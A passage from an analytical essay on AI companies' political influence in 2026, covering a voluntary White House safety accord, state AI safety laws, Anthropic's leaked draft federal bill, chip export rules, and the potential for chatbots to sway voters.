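By Dahl's measure, Zuckerberg successfully initiated a proposal, and Huang was at least a subleader. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that committed them to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by their boards. It set no penalties and originally had no timetable. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation the government's official response to a series of AI safety failures.

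The executives converted their control over AI into political influence. Trump needed the people who ran the AI companies because only they could promise to change how those companies worked. A rich property developer could have drafted a page on AI safety, but his signature would not have committed any AI company to follow it. Wealth therefore does not fully explain the accord, though it may explain how some of the executives gained access. The Brockmans had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump.

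How much influence this shows depends on what Trump would have done otherwise. He had vowed not to "stifle" AI, so he may already have wanted light rules. As with the Citizens Action Commission, agreement alone does not show who gave way, if anyone did. The public seems to have wanted stricter rules. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent said it would be good to slow AI development.

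Zuckerberg's influence also had limits. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Amodei, who has argued for slower development, signed but called the accord only "a start".

The companies then helped set their own deadlines. On 3 December their leaders and the heads of Trump's AI task force agreed on the dates, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The accord provides no punishment for missing these dates.

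### Laws and export rules

AI companies have been less successful at preventing binding laws, at least in the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) says the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

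Leading the Future wanted national rules that would override laws like these, but so far it has not got them. That is a failure for its donors but not for every AI notable, since Anthropic paid for much of the effort to elect one of the New York law's authors. We also cannot tell from a law's passage what lobbyists removed from it, so a proper count would compare each law with its first draft and identify who asked for the changes.

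The federal government has opposed state regulation too. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Axios reports that he instead made the AI super PACs and wealthy technology executives an issue in his campaign for the state Senate, and won. His victory shows that a politician could defy both the president and the industry's money and still win, though his bill may still not pass.

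Anthropic tried to initiate a federal law. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the company had been circulating a draft bill in Congress and that Politico published the draft on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

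Expertise gives an AI company an advantage in drafting technical rules for advanced models, because few legislators could write them. But while a draft remains unadopted, it is too early to say whether the company has converted its expertise into influence. The draft would count as an initiation, in Dahl's terms, if the next Congress passed its main provisions.

The 2027 Congress should provide a much better test of the companies' influence than the accord did. Hashim expects it to pass a law with tough standards and compulsory testing early in 2027. With 56 senators, the Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and Trump could still veto the result. If the law passes over the companies' objections, they will have lost an open conflict on the issue that matters most to them. If it fails, the question will be whether the companies stopped it or Trump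 did so for his own reasons.

Chip export rules are harder to classify as wins or losses for the companies. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The rule may be a defeat for Nvidia, since chip makers usually gain from having more customers. Before counting it as either a win or a loss, though, a researcher would need to know who first proposed it, whether Huang tried to stop it, and whether officials had considered anything stricter.

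### Resources that companies have not used

AI companies have far more money than they have put into politics. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) gives planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, Google's parent company, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The four companies' plans total as much as $740 billion, much of it for data centres. AI super PACs spent about $1 on congressional races for every $9,400 of that planned spending.

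In Dahl's terms this is an enormous amount of slack, though the companies have committed most of the money to construction and could not simply spend it on politicians. The figures show concentrated wealth, and perhaps concentrated computing power in the future, but not influence over any particular decision. If the midterms are a guide, spending much more on advertisements might also bring little influence.

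Control of the models themselves is less concentrated. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Downloadable models therefore give a company's opponents an alternative. Raschka's comparison leaves out unreleased models, so companies' own staff may have a longer lead over downloadable models.

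Chatbots could give their owners a more direct form of political influence. AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 21 per cent of American adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. By changing its chatbot's answers, a company could reach many of these people without buying an advertisement, which it could not do with wealth alone. But the poll did not measure persuasion, and it does not show that any company tried to change a vote. In New Haven, John Day Jackson's newspapers did not stop Lee from winning. To find out whether a chatbot's owner could do better, researchers would have to ask the chatbot the same political questions repeatedly during a campaign, record any change that favoured the owner, and test whether it altered how people voted.
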